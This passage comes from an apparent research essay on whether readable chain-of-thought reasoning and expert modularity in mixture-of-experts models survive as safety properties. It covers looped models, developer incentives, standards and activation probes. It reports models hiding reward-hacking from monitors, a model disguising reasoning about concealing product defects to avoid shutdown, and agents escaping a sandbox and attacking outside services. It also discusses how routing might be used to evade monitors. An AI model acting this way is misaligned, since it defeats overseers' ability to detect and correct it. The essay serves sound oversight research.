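The two properties also differ in whether anyone would notice a decline. OpenAI first published a CoT controllability score in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Because OpenAI kept measuring, it could see the score jump in later models, and Pachocki and colleagues could look for causes across several generations.

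Researchers could build an equivalent score for experts by choosing groups of experts in advance, removing them from each new model, and measuring how much of the damage stayed within the intended subject, as Salomone and colleagues did once for Command A+. No developer is known to publish such a score. If a new load-balancing rule spread each subject across many experts, overseers would learn of it only if someone happened to repeat the test.

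Repairing the two properties also takes different resources. Bakker and Anwar (*Monitorability Is Trainable*, 2026) reward a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's output, which needs no labelled data or monitor. Monitorability improved in all three models they had deliberately made harder to monitor. By contrast, the methods that force knowledge into separate experts need labelled examples of each subject.

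### Can a model change its own routing?

A model can alter its CoT when asked, and Astra sometimes wrote less when it knew that a monitor was reading. Nothing comparable seems to be known about routing. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compared the experts that models use for harmful and harmless prompts. The difference was clear in OLMoE and weaker in Mixtral, which has fewer and larger experts. This shows that routing responds to content, as it must if experts specialise, but not that a model can change its routing to avoid scrutiny.

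Models may have less deliberate control over routing than over text. Training often rewards them for following instructions about what they write, but ordinary training never does so for instructions about which experts they use. A model can also reread its CoT and notice a forbidden word, but it can't read its own routing record.

Indirect control is more plausible. The router's scores depend on a token's vector, so a model that discussed a dangerous chemical in another language or under a code name would probably activate different experts. A developer could also cause this shift by training a model against a monitor that reads the routing. The router might then learn to send suspicious content to other experts, much as penalising "bad thoughts" taught models to leave them out of their written reasoning.

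Researchers could test whether a model can control its routing with modest resources and an open-weight model. They could tell the model that a monitor watches certain experts, describe what those experts respond to, and check whether it can still solve the same problems while using those experts less. Until someone does this, the lack of evidence that models manipulate their routing is little reason to think they can't.

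### How looped MoE models affect both

*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes Loopie, a model that stores 20 billion parameters and uses about 2 billion per token. It has 27 layers with 128 experts each, which gives researchers 3,456 experts to inspect. But it runs every layer twice, choosing eight experts each time, so it can take twice as many steps before each token as it could if it ran each layer once. It can therefore leave more of its reasoning unwritten.

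MoE also makes looping more attractive to developers. Extra experts can restore the capacity that a looped model gives up to make room for its second pass, as in *SMELT*. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) also points out that an ordinary looped model uses the same weights on every pass, while an MoE router can choose different experts each time, so later passes can apply parameters not yet used on that token.

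Chen and colleagues, who work at Meta, trained models with different numbers of experts and passes, then fitted a formula for how much looping adds:

gain = c × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/d))

R is the number of passes. The gain is the number of extra parameters that would help the model as much as the extra passes do, divided by the number of parameters in the looped layers. It never exceeds c, and it approaches c more slowly when d is larger. The values of c and d rise by the same factor when a model uses a smaller share of its experts per token. The table uses invented values, with c = 1 and d = 2 for one model, and c = 2 and d = 4 for a sparser one.

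| Passes | Gain in the first model | Gain in the sparser model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 1.65 |

Going from four passes to eight adds about 0.2 in the first model and 0.6 in the sparser one. So a developer that adds experts to get more out of each unit of computation also has more reason to loop the model, and more looping lets the model do more without writing it down.

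Chen and colleagues also trained a looped MoE with 1.3 billion parameters on about 3 trillion tokens. With four or five passes, it roughly matched a 2.9-billion-parameter MoE on two reasoning tests, but it averaged 47 over 14 benchmarks, compared with the larger model's 50. With a single pass, the looped model averaged 37. Whoever runs such a model can add hidden steps without retraining it, and Greenblatt fears this kind of "dial" on larger models. However, the benefit had almost stopped growing by the fifth pass, and the researchers measured test scores, not how much the models wrote.

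Memory also affects the choice. For a fixed training budget, their formula predicts that the best model that fits its weights in 3 GB would run its middle layers twice, while the best 10 GB model would have more experts and no loops. Developers with plenty of memory may therefore have less use for loops, although the same formula predicts that larger training budgets favour more passes. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) proposes a way to make additional passes worthwhile and tests it on models of up to about 1.7 billion parameters.

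In *LoopTitan*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) dispute that reusing layers helps at all. They applied the *SMELT* recipe to a 12-layer MoE one step at a time, adding layer reuse last. The looped version ran its middle six layers twice, with 88 experts in each. The control had 12 separate middle layers with 44 experts in each, so both versions had the same number of experts and used 18 layer passes per token. The looped version reduced the loss by about 0.6% and the control by about 0.7%, a difference within the noise. Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, reduced the loss by about 2.4% on its own.

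Most of the recipe's improvement came from making the model deeper and narrower. *SMELT* had found that an ordinary MoE got slightly worse when its depth rose from 12 to 18 layers, and Tian and colleagues don't know why their results differ. Their largest models had 3 billion parameters, so reuse might still help at larger scales.

This dispute matters less for overseers than it seems, because the looped version and the control both take 18 layer steps before each token, compared with 12 in the original. If Tian and colleagues are right, a developer can get the extra hidden depth by spreading a model's experts over more layers, and a rule limiting loops would not prevent this.

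MoE may reduce how much of their reasoning models write out, even without extra depth. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between lower perplexity and unwritten reasoning. MoE lowers perplexity for a given amount of computation, so it has probably helped models leave more of their reasoning out of the text. However, the post's summary doesn't single out MoE, and testing this would require comparing models with and without experts at equal computation.

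### When would a developer keep the property?

A simple condition describes the choice between a design that has an incidental safety property and a more efficient one that lacks it. The developer keeps the property as long as

value to the developer + cost of switching > saving from the alternative design

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a developer spends $500 million on computation to train and run one generation of a model, and an alternative design would save 10% of that, or $50 million. Readable reasoning is worth $30 million to the developer because it helps engineers find faults in training and catch misbehaving agents. Switching would also cost $25 million in new software, repeated tests and replacement monitors. The total loss from switching would be $55 million, slightly more than the saving, so the developer keeps the readable design. It would switch if the saving rose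 above 11%.

The result changes over a longer period because the developer pays the switching cost once but gets the saving with every generation. Over two generations, the saving is $100 million, while the left side is $85 million (two lots of $30 million plus $25 million). A developer that plans further ahead is therefore more likely to give up the property.

Competition has the same effect. Fortune (2026) reported just before Astra's release that many businesses were complaining about the cost of frontier models, so a developer that lowers its costs can win customers. Suppose two identical developers are each deciding whether to switch from the readable design, and one that switches alone takes customers worth $20 million from the other. The developer that switches gains 50 + 20 − 30 − 25, or $15 million, compared with both keeping the readable design, and its rival loses $20 million.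 If the rival then switches too, it wins its customers back and cuts its loss to $5 million, but the first developer is now also $5 million worse off than at the start. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by switching whatever the other does, yet both are worse off than if neither had switched.

Much of the value of oversight also goes to people outside the company. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. They list incidents in which agents harmed outsiders, including one in which OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems and another in which Anthropic agents sent a false tip to a police department. If readable reasoning is worth another $60 million to such outsiders, it is worth keeping for society as a whole unless dropping it saves more than $115 million.

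| Whose interests count | What the saving must exceed | As a share of computing costs |
|---|---|---|
| A developer without rivals | $55 million | 11% |
| A developer that could win or lose customers | $35 million | 7% |
| Everyone, including outsiders | $115 million | 23% |

With a 10% saving, a developer without rivals keeps the property and a developer with rivals gives it up, even though keeping it would be better for society. *SMELT* estimated savings of roughly 7 to 18%, which is almost entirely within the range where competing developers would switch against the public interest. That overlap depends on values invented for the example, and evidence from Tian and colleagues suggests the saving may not require looping. The example shows which way competition and outside benefits move the decision, but not how large the real thresholds are.

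The value of readable reasoning to the developer can also change. Understanding AI notes that research into models' internal workings has yielded few practical ways to supervise them, so a developer that lost readable reasoning would have little to replace it with, which makes it more valuable. But as models write down less of what they are doing, the text becomes less useful to overseers, and the developer has less reason to protect what remains.

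The property would be hard to recover once lost. In the example without rivals, a developer keeps readable reasoning if it is worth more than $25 million. A developer that had already switched would have to give up the $50 million saving and pay perhaps another $25 million to go back, so readable reasoning would have to be worth more than $75 million.

Developers face a milder version of the same choice when they pick between a large model and a smaller one that reasons for longer and is easier to monitor. They can easily switch between sizes, so little besides the value of monitoring keeps them from giving up the smaller model.

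The condition is even less favourable to experts. If no developer uses them for oversight, their value on the left side is close to zero, and changing a load-balancing rule takes little work. Even a 1% saving could justify a rule that mixed subjects together. Experts that people can interpret will last as long as the most efficient designs happen to produce them.

### Objections to the parallel

The comparison may mislead because reasoning text is behaviour, which a prompt can change within seconds, while the division into experts is structure, which stays the same until someone retrains or edits the model. This difference explains why researchers measure control over text and not over routing.

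Yet both properties depend on design and training. Designers choose the number of experts, but each expert's role is learned in training and depends on the balancing rule. The design also affects how much a model can work out between tokens. Redwood Research measures this with opaque serial depth and proposes that companies share information about how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. Pachocki gave a rough figure when he said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In both cases, the part that helps people most, readable words or experts with a recognisable job, is learned, so outsiders can't verify it from a description of the architecture and have to test the trained model.

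A more damaging objection is that expert modularity was never a real safety property, and the evidence largely supports this. Experts have given researchers places to look, but no overseer is known to have used the experts that standard training produced to catch misbehaviour or safely remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. Because readable reasoning works as a safety property and expert modularity has mostly failed its tests as one, only the first can show how a working safety property decays. The MoE case does show that a visible division in a model's design can look useful for oversight long before anyone has tested whether it is. This assessment would change if a monitor that watched experts caught something that monitors reading the text and the actions had missed.

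Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, calls it "cosmically" lucky that models began to reason in text. Korbak also speaks of luck in his talk, but gives two reasons why monitoring works: transformers need to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and models struggle to suppress information even when told to. Given these reasons, others might object to treating written reasoning as luck.

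These are good reasons to avoid the word "luck", but a property can have a firm cause and still be incidental. Engine noise had a firm cause, and it faded when another kind of motor became practical. Korbak's second reason has already weakened with Astra. The first still holds for long tasks, and it makes switching harder, because a developer that wanted to do without text would need a different architecture and new ways to train it. But the need to write only ensures that the text exists, and the text could still become unreadable. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model have no comparable protection.

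## What can keep such a property in place?

*Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* calls readable reasoning a "happy accident" and urges close attention to the later stages of training, which could spoil it. Some ways of protecting it require almost no sacrifice, while others require developers to give up performance or accept outside rules.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

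On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that it hopes to build into safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

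The main evidence for this rule is Baker's experiment, in which penalising "bad thoughts" taught models to hide them. To follow it, a developer only needs to remove the CoT from what graders receive and check that it stays removed. But the rule could prevent developers from using process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this method might make models safer and may require training the CoT.

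The main objection to keeping graders away from the CoT is that they can still change it, because training on answers can spill over into the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies a second route: the answer depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of the answers that follow bland reasoning and 60% of those that follow frank reasoning. Bland reasoning then earns above-average scores, and training makes it more common. The paper reports two countermeasures that together improved the balance between monitorability and task performance. Keeping graders away from the CoT is therefore a sensible minimum, but developers still have to measure whether the reasoning stays informative.

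### Measuring monitorability and publishing the results

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommended that developers publish monitorability evaluations, avoid training CoTs to "look nice", prefer architectures that need a CoT for long reasoning, and use monitorability scores to guide their design decisions. For example, a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

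The Forum qualifies the middle two norms with "all else equal" and says that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. This leaves developers a lot of room, since they usually consider a new architecture for its other advantages. Seven months later, OpenAI released Astra, which was less monitorable than its predecessor.

Publishing results did make that decline visible. OpenAI has added monitorability scores to the system cards of older models, including o3 and GPT-5, so readers can follow the trend. It has also released test data and code that other developers could use, although some of the tests rely on private or restricted data. draganover wants every frontier developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their unwritten reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

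Scoring a property helps protect it only if a bad score has consequences. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) suggests a two-part argument that those consequences could depend on. A developer would first show that a model has no dangerous capabilities when it works without a CoT, and then that a monitor can detect any dangerous capability that the CoT makes possible. If either part failed, the developer would need another argument for releasing the model.

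Astra shows how the first part could fail. If a model can silently do work that takes a person 15 to 40 minutes, the developer has to show that this much work is not enough to do anything dangerous. The second part is no easier, because the developer needs evidence that monitors catch models trying to evade them.

### Training models to write informative reasoning

Bakker and Anwar train the CoT deliberately, which the measures above avoid. Their October 2026 paper uses the mutual information between the CoT and the output:

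I(O; Z | X)

X is the prompt, Z is the CoT and O is the output. The quantity measures how much reading the CoT reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

The researchers estimate it by having the model attempt the same prompt several times. Each CoT then earns the reward

r = (1 ÷ L) × [log p(o | x, z) − log p̄(o | x)]

Here p(o | x, z) is the probability that the model writes output o after prompt x and its own CoT z, p̄(o | x) is the average of that probability over all the CoTs in the group, and L is the number of tokens in o.

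Suppose a model cheats in two of four attempts at a coding task. If all four CoTs contain only "write the function", each output is as likely after the other CoTs as after its own, so the reward is zero. If instead two CoTs mention storing the expected results in a table and two describe a general solution, each output is likely after two of the CoTs and almost impossible after the other two. Its probability after its own CoT is then twice the average, so the term in brackets is log 2, or about 0.69. A CoT that reveals cheating gets the same reward as one that reveals honest work, so the reward gives the model no incentive to hide the cheating.

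Bakker and Anwar add two safeguards. They cap the reward for the most informative quarter of CoTs, so that training concentrates on the rest. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given CoT. Without this penalty, the model might invent a private code in which "check the edge cases" means "cheat". A monitor would learn nothing from such a CoT, even though it would predict the output well. The original model would rarely cheat after writing that phrase, so adopting the code would incur a penalty.

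An earlier paper from an overlapping team explains why the reward alone is not enough. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, call whatever the monitor wants to know Y, for example whether the model cheated. If δ is the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the CoT as well as the prompt, then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

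If the CoT carries 0.02 nats of information about cheating, the monitor can gain at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Information about the output is necessary for any gain but does not guarantee one, because a CoT could predict every variable name in a program without revealing whether the program cheats.

Real monitors do worse than the ideal one because they may misunderstand the reasoning or misjudge the behaviour it describes. Anwar and colleagues expect misjudgement to be the larger problem for now, since current models are poor at hiding messages in ordinary text.

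#### Three damaged models

Bakker and Anwar tested whether their method could repair models whose reasoning had become less informative in three different ways.

The first was a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to shorten its reasoning. Its monitorability on difficult science questions, as rated by another model, had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction.

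The second was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to pass visible coding tests by cheating and to hide this from a monitor. The table shows its behaviour before the repair, after training with the reward alone, and after training with both the reward and the penalty.

| | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that solve the task | Cheating caught | Other attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
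| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With both parts of the method, the number of undetected cheats per 100 attempts fell from about 85 to 17, mostly because the model cheated less, not because detection improved. The model mainly learned to write different reasoning that led to correct code, rather than disclosing the same tricks.

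Monitoring can be scored by g-mean², the share of cheating caught multiplied by the share of other attempts cleared. The score is about 0.44 for the reward alone and 0.36 with the penalty, which is no evidence that the penalty improves monitoring. The penalty's advantages are fewer false alarms and more than twice as many solved tasks.

Training on invented documents had taught the last model, another copy of gpt-oss-120b, to conceal product defects from customers. Other documents described a CoT monitor and said that the model would be shut down if the monitor found it reasoning about concealment. The model learned to disguise its strategy, although nobody had rewarded or punished its reasoning. The repair reduced the share of relevant conversations in which it denied defects from 55.6% to 24.5%, and raised the share of denials that the monitor caught from 39.5% to 93.1%. With the reward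 alone and no penalty, the denials disappeared. The penalty probably preserved some of them because it keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, which was already bad in this case.

#### Does training the text recreate the problem?

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to avoid, where appropriate, training the chain of thought for purposes other than better outputs and actions. This method does train it for another purpose, but it is still safer than rewarding reasoning that looks good, because it doesn't reward the model for sounding innocent and uses no monitor whose weaknesses the model could learn.

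But a model could earn the reward without showing how it reached its decision. As Anwar and colleagues note, a CoT can be informative because it explains an answer after the fact or contains part of it. A model that had already decided, without writing out its reasoning, could add a sentence stating its choice. This would help a monitor block a harmful action but would reveal little about the motive. The researchers did not see models simply copying their outputs into the CoT, though they acknowledge that the objective could encourage this.

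Rewarding a model for openness also makes a frank CoT weaker evidence. If developers have never rewarded openness, an admission of cheating is hard to explain as a performance for their benefit. After such training, the model could be open on familiar tasks out of learned habit and still not be open on unfamiliar ones.

In one check, Bakker and Anwar found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control its CoT after accounting for length. Reasoning did grow longer, from about 33 to 61 sentences in a test of ethical judgement. They have not yet tested whether the improvements survive later training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor. For now, the method makes most sense for repairing models whose reasoning has already lost information, because a failure would do less damage there. Yan and Hewitt's method of training models to describe their reward also acts on the text, but it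 depends on correctly guessing what the reward favours.

### Paying for readable reasoning

Developers can also give up some efficiency to keep such a property, either by choosing a smaller model that reasons at greater length or by turning down a cheaper architecture that would weaken it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends turning down such architectures until interpretability methods offer similar insight into models.

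*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes making models write more by teaching them to skip the remaining layers on tokens that are easy to predict. In the 100-layer example, a model that stopped at layer 40 could take at most 40 hidden steps before that token. Skipping layers would also save computation, which might offset some of the computation needed for the extra text. But the model could still use all 100 layers on difficult tokens, where hidden reasoning is probably most useful. This is a research proposal that has not been tested as a safeguard, and its developers were looking for collaborators.

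Developers have commercial reasons to hide a model's reasoning as well as to shorten it. Rivals who can read a model's CoT can train their own models to imitate it. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full CoT and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

Hiding reasoning from customers need not harm monitoring, because the developer can still read it. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing internal CoTs because it fears that public attention would press developers to "sanitize" them. But if the reasoning stays secret, outsiders must rely on the developer's account. Giving evaluators confidential access would avoid both problems, provided the developer does not restrict how they analyse the text. OpenAI temporarily imposed such a restriction on UK AISI.

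All these choices are harder to sustain when competitors make different ones, and shared rules are meant to ease that pressure.

### Standards and laws

In September 2026, days after Astra's launch, OpenAI's global affairs chief called for mandatory national regulation based on models' capabilities. Lehane (2026) adds in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company will support state legislation until Congress acts. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

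OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November. Jakub Pachocki suggested that developers promise not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they could monitor AI behaviour better. His example of a sufficient advance was a successor to CoT monitors, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability.

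The limits would use the logarithm of perplexity, which falls as models improve. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts it at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki expects further capabilities between 0.7 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

A limit based on perplexity would apply at about the time overseers needed better monitors, because models with lower perplexity do more reasoning without writing it down. But perplexity covers only part of what makes models capable or hard to monitor. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses, including that developers use different test data and that CoT reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as a good candidate for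 one measure among several. A standard should therefore test monitorability directly and use perplexity only to decide when the test is due.

Enforcement is the larger gap. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not explain how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. It also reports that OpenAI calculated its perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI says it paused training in September at "a real competitive cost" without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. A shared limit would reduce that disadvantage only if the closest rivals accepted it and could check one another's compliance.

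Existing law does less to keep reasoning readable. Neither California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to require it of developers, though the EU code mentions transparency into CoT reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) describes how the company's practices fit both the act and the code. UK AISI advises preserving the means of oversight by design, but its advice has no legal force.

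A duty to keep evidence might be easier to introduce than a rule about architecture. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Agents' reasoning was central to explaining the Hugging Face attack, so transcripts are obvious evidence to keep. OpenAI's September guidelines already recommend storing them in a form that nobody can alter.

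Keeping transcripts helps investigators only if models still write their reasoning down. O'Keefe and Winter go further in their November essay, arguing that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". Lawmakers could turn that principle into a minimum monitorability score for high-risk uses, though they would need tests that developers could not easily game.

Road safety offers a precedent for regulating to preserve an incidental safety property. The noise of combustion engines happened to warn pedestrians, and hybrid and electric cars are much quieter at low speed. In December 2010, the US Congress passed a law directing the road safety agency, NHTSA, to require a warning sound. In 2011, NHTSA reported that hybrids were about 35% more likely than comparable combustion cars to hit a pedestrian. It issued its rule in 2016, covering speeds up to 30 km/h, and carmakers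 had to comply fully by March 2021. The EU has required artificial sound on new types of hybrid and electric car since July 2019 and on all new ones since July 2021. A similar substitute would not work for readable reasoning. A loudspeaker can replace engine noise because pedestrians need only to hear the car, and an inspector can check the sound with a microphone. If a model generated readable text separately from its real reasoning, that text would be worse than none, because overseers might believe it.

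### What would preserve useful experts?

Ordinary training does not give experts clear subjects, so leaving them alone would preserve very little modularity. The easiest improvement is the global-batch balancing that Qiu and colleagues tested, which developers already have a reason to adopt because it also improves performance. Publishing a removal score for each new model would take a little more effort.

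Neither step would make dangerous knowledge removable. To do that, developers would have to impose the separation, label training data and accept slightly less efficient training. They would pay for this themselves unless customers wanted the result. Some customers might, because Roland and colleagues' method would let a developer sell vetted buyers a version that includes knowledge the developer withholds from everyone else.

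Where no such market exists, a regulator could require developers to show that they can remove specified knowledge and that it stays removed after retraining. Requiring mixture-of-experts models would be misguided, because the imposed modules also work in ordinary transformers.

### Monitoring a model's internal activity

The most developed substitute for reading the CoT is monitoring activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An activation probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a chosen pattern in those numbers, such as one associated with unsafe behaviour.

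OpenAI already uses probes as the first layer of its monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Reviewer models then examine reasoning and tool use, and other AI agents can investigate the full transcript. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the classifiers check every token the model generates. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within the next 30 minutes. The system adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

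OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through this system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In a real incident in September, the system flagged an agent's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

These results show that the whole system can raise an alarm quickly. They don't show that probes could replace written reasoning, because the system's later layers still read it. OpenAI also knew what had happened in the Hugging Face attack when it ran the replay, which made success easier than it would be against an unfamiliar attack.

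Bakker and Anwar compare a probe with text monitors more directly. On a set of harmful requests called HarmBench, they used part of a model's CoT to predict whether its response would be safe. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, so guessing gives 50%. The probe scored 71.4%, and the better of two text monitors scored 63.8%. After they trained the model to write more informative reasoning, the probe reached 80.2% and the text monitor 74.6%. The probe also did better on the other two benchmarks.

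The probe's lead is less useful than it looks, because a probe must be trained on examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect. A person or model reading a CoT can notice something nobody thought to look for, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. The probe also read activations produced while the model was reasoning in text, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would work on a model that reasons only in vectors.

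In January, the Frontier Model Forum judged that interpretability methods could not yet match CoT monitoring. In November, Pachocki still described a successor to CoT monitors as a milestone to reach, and he expected current methods of checking models' alignment to degrade further. Developers can also limit what a model can do, even if no one understands its reasoning. OpenAI now believes frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out so it can find the gaps.
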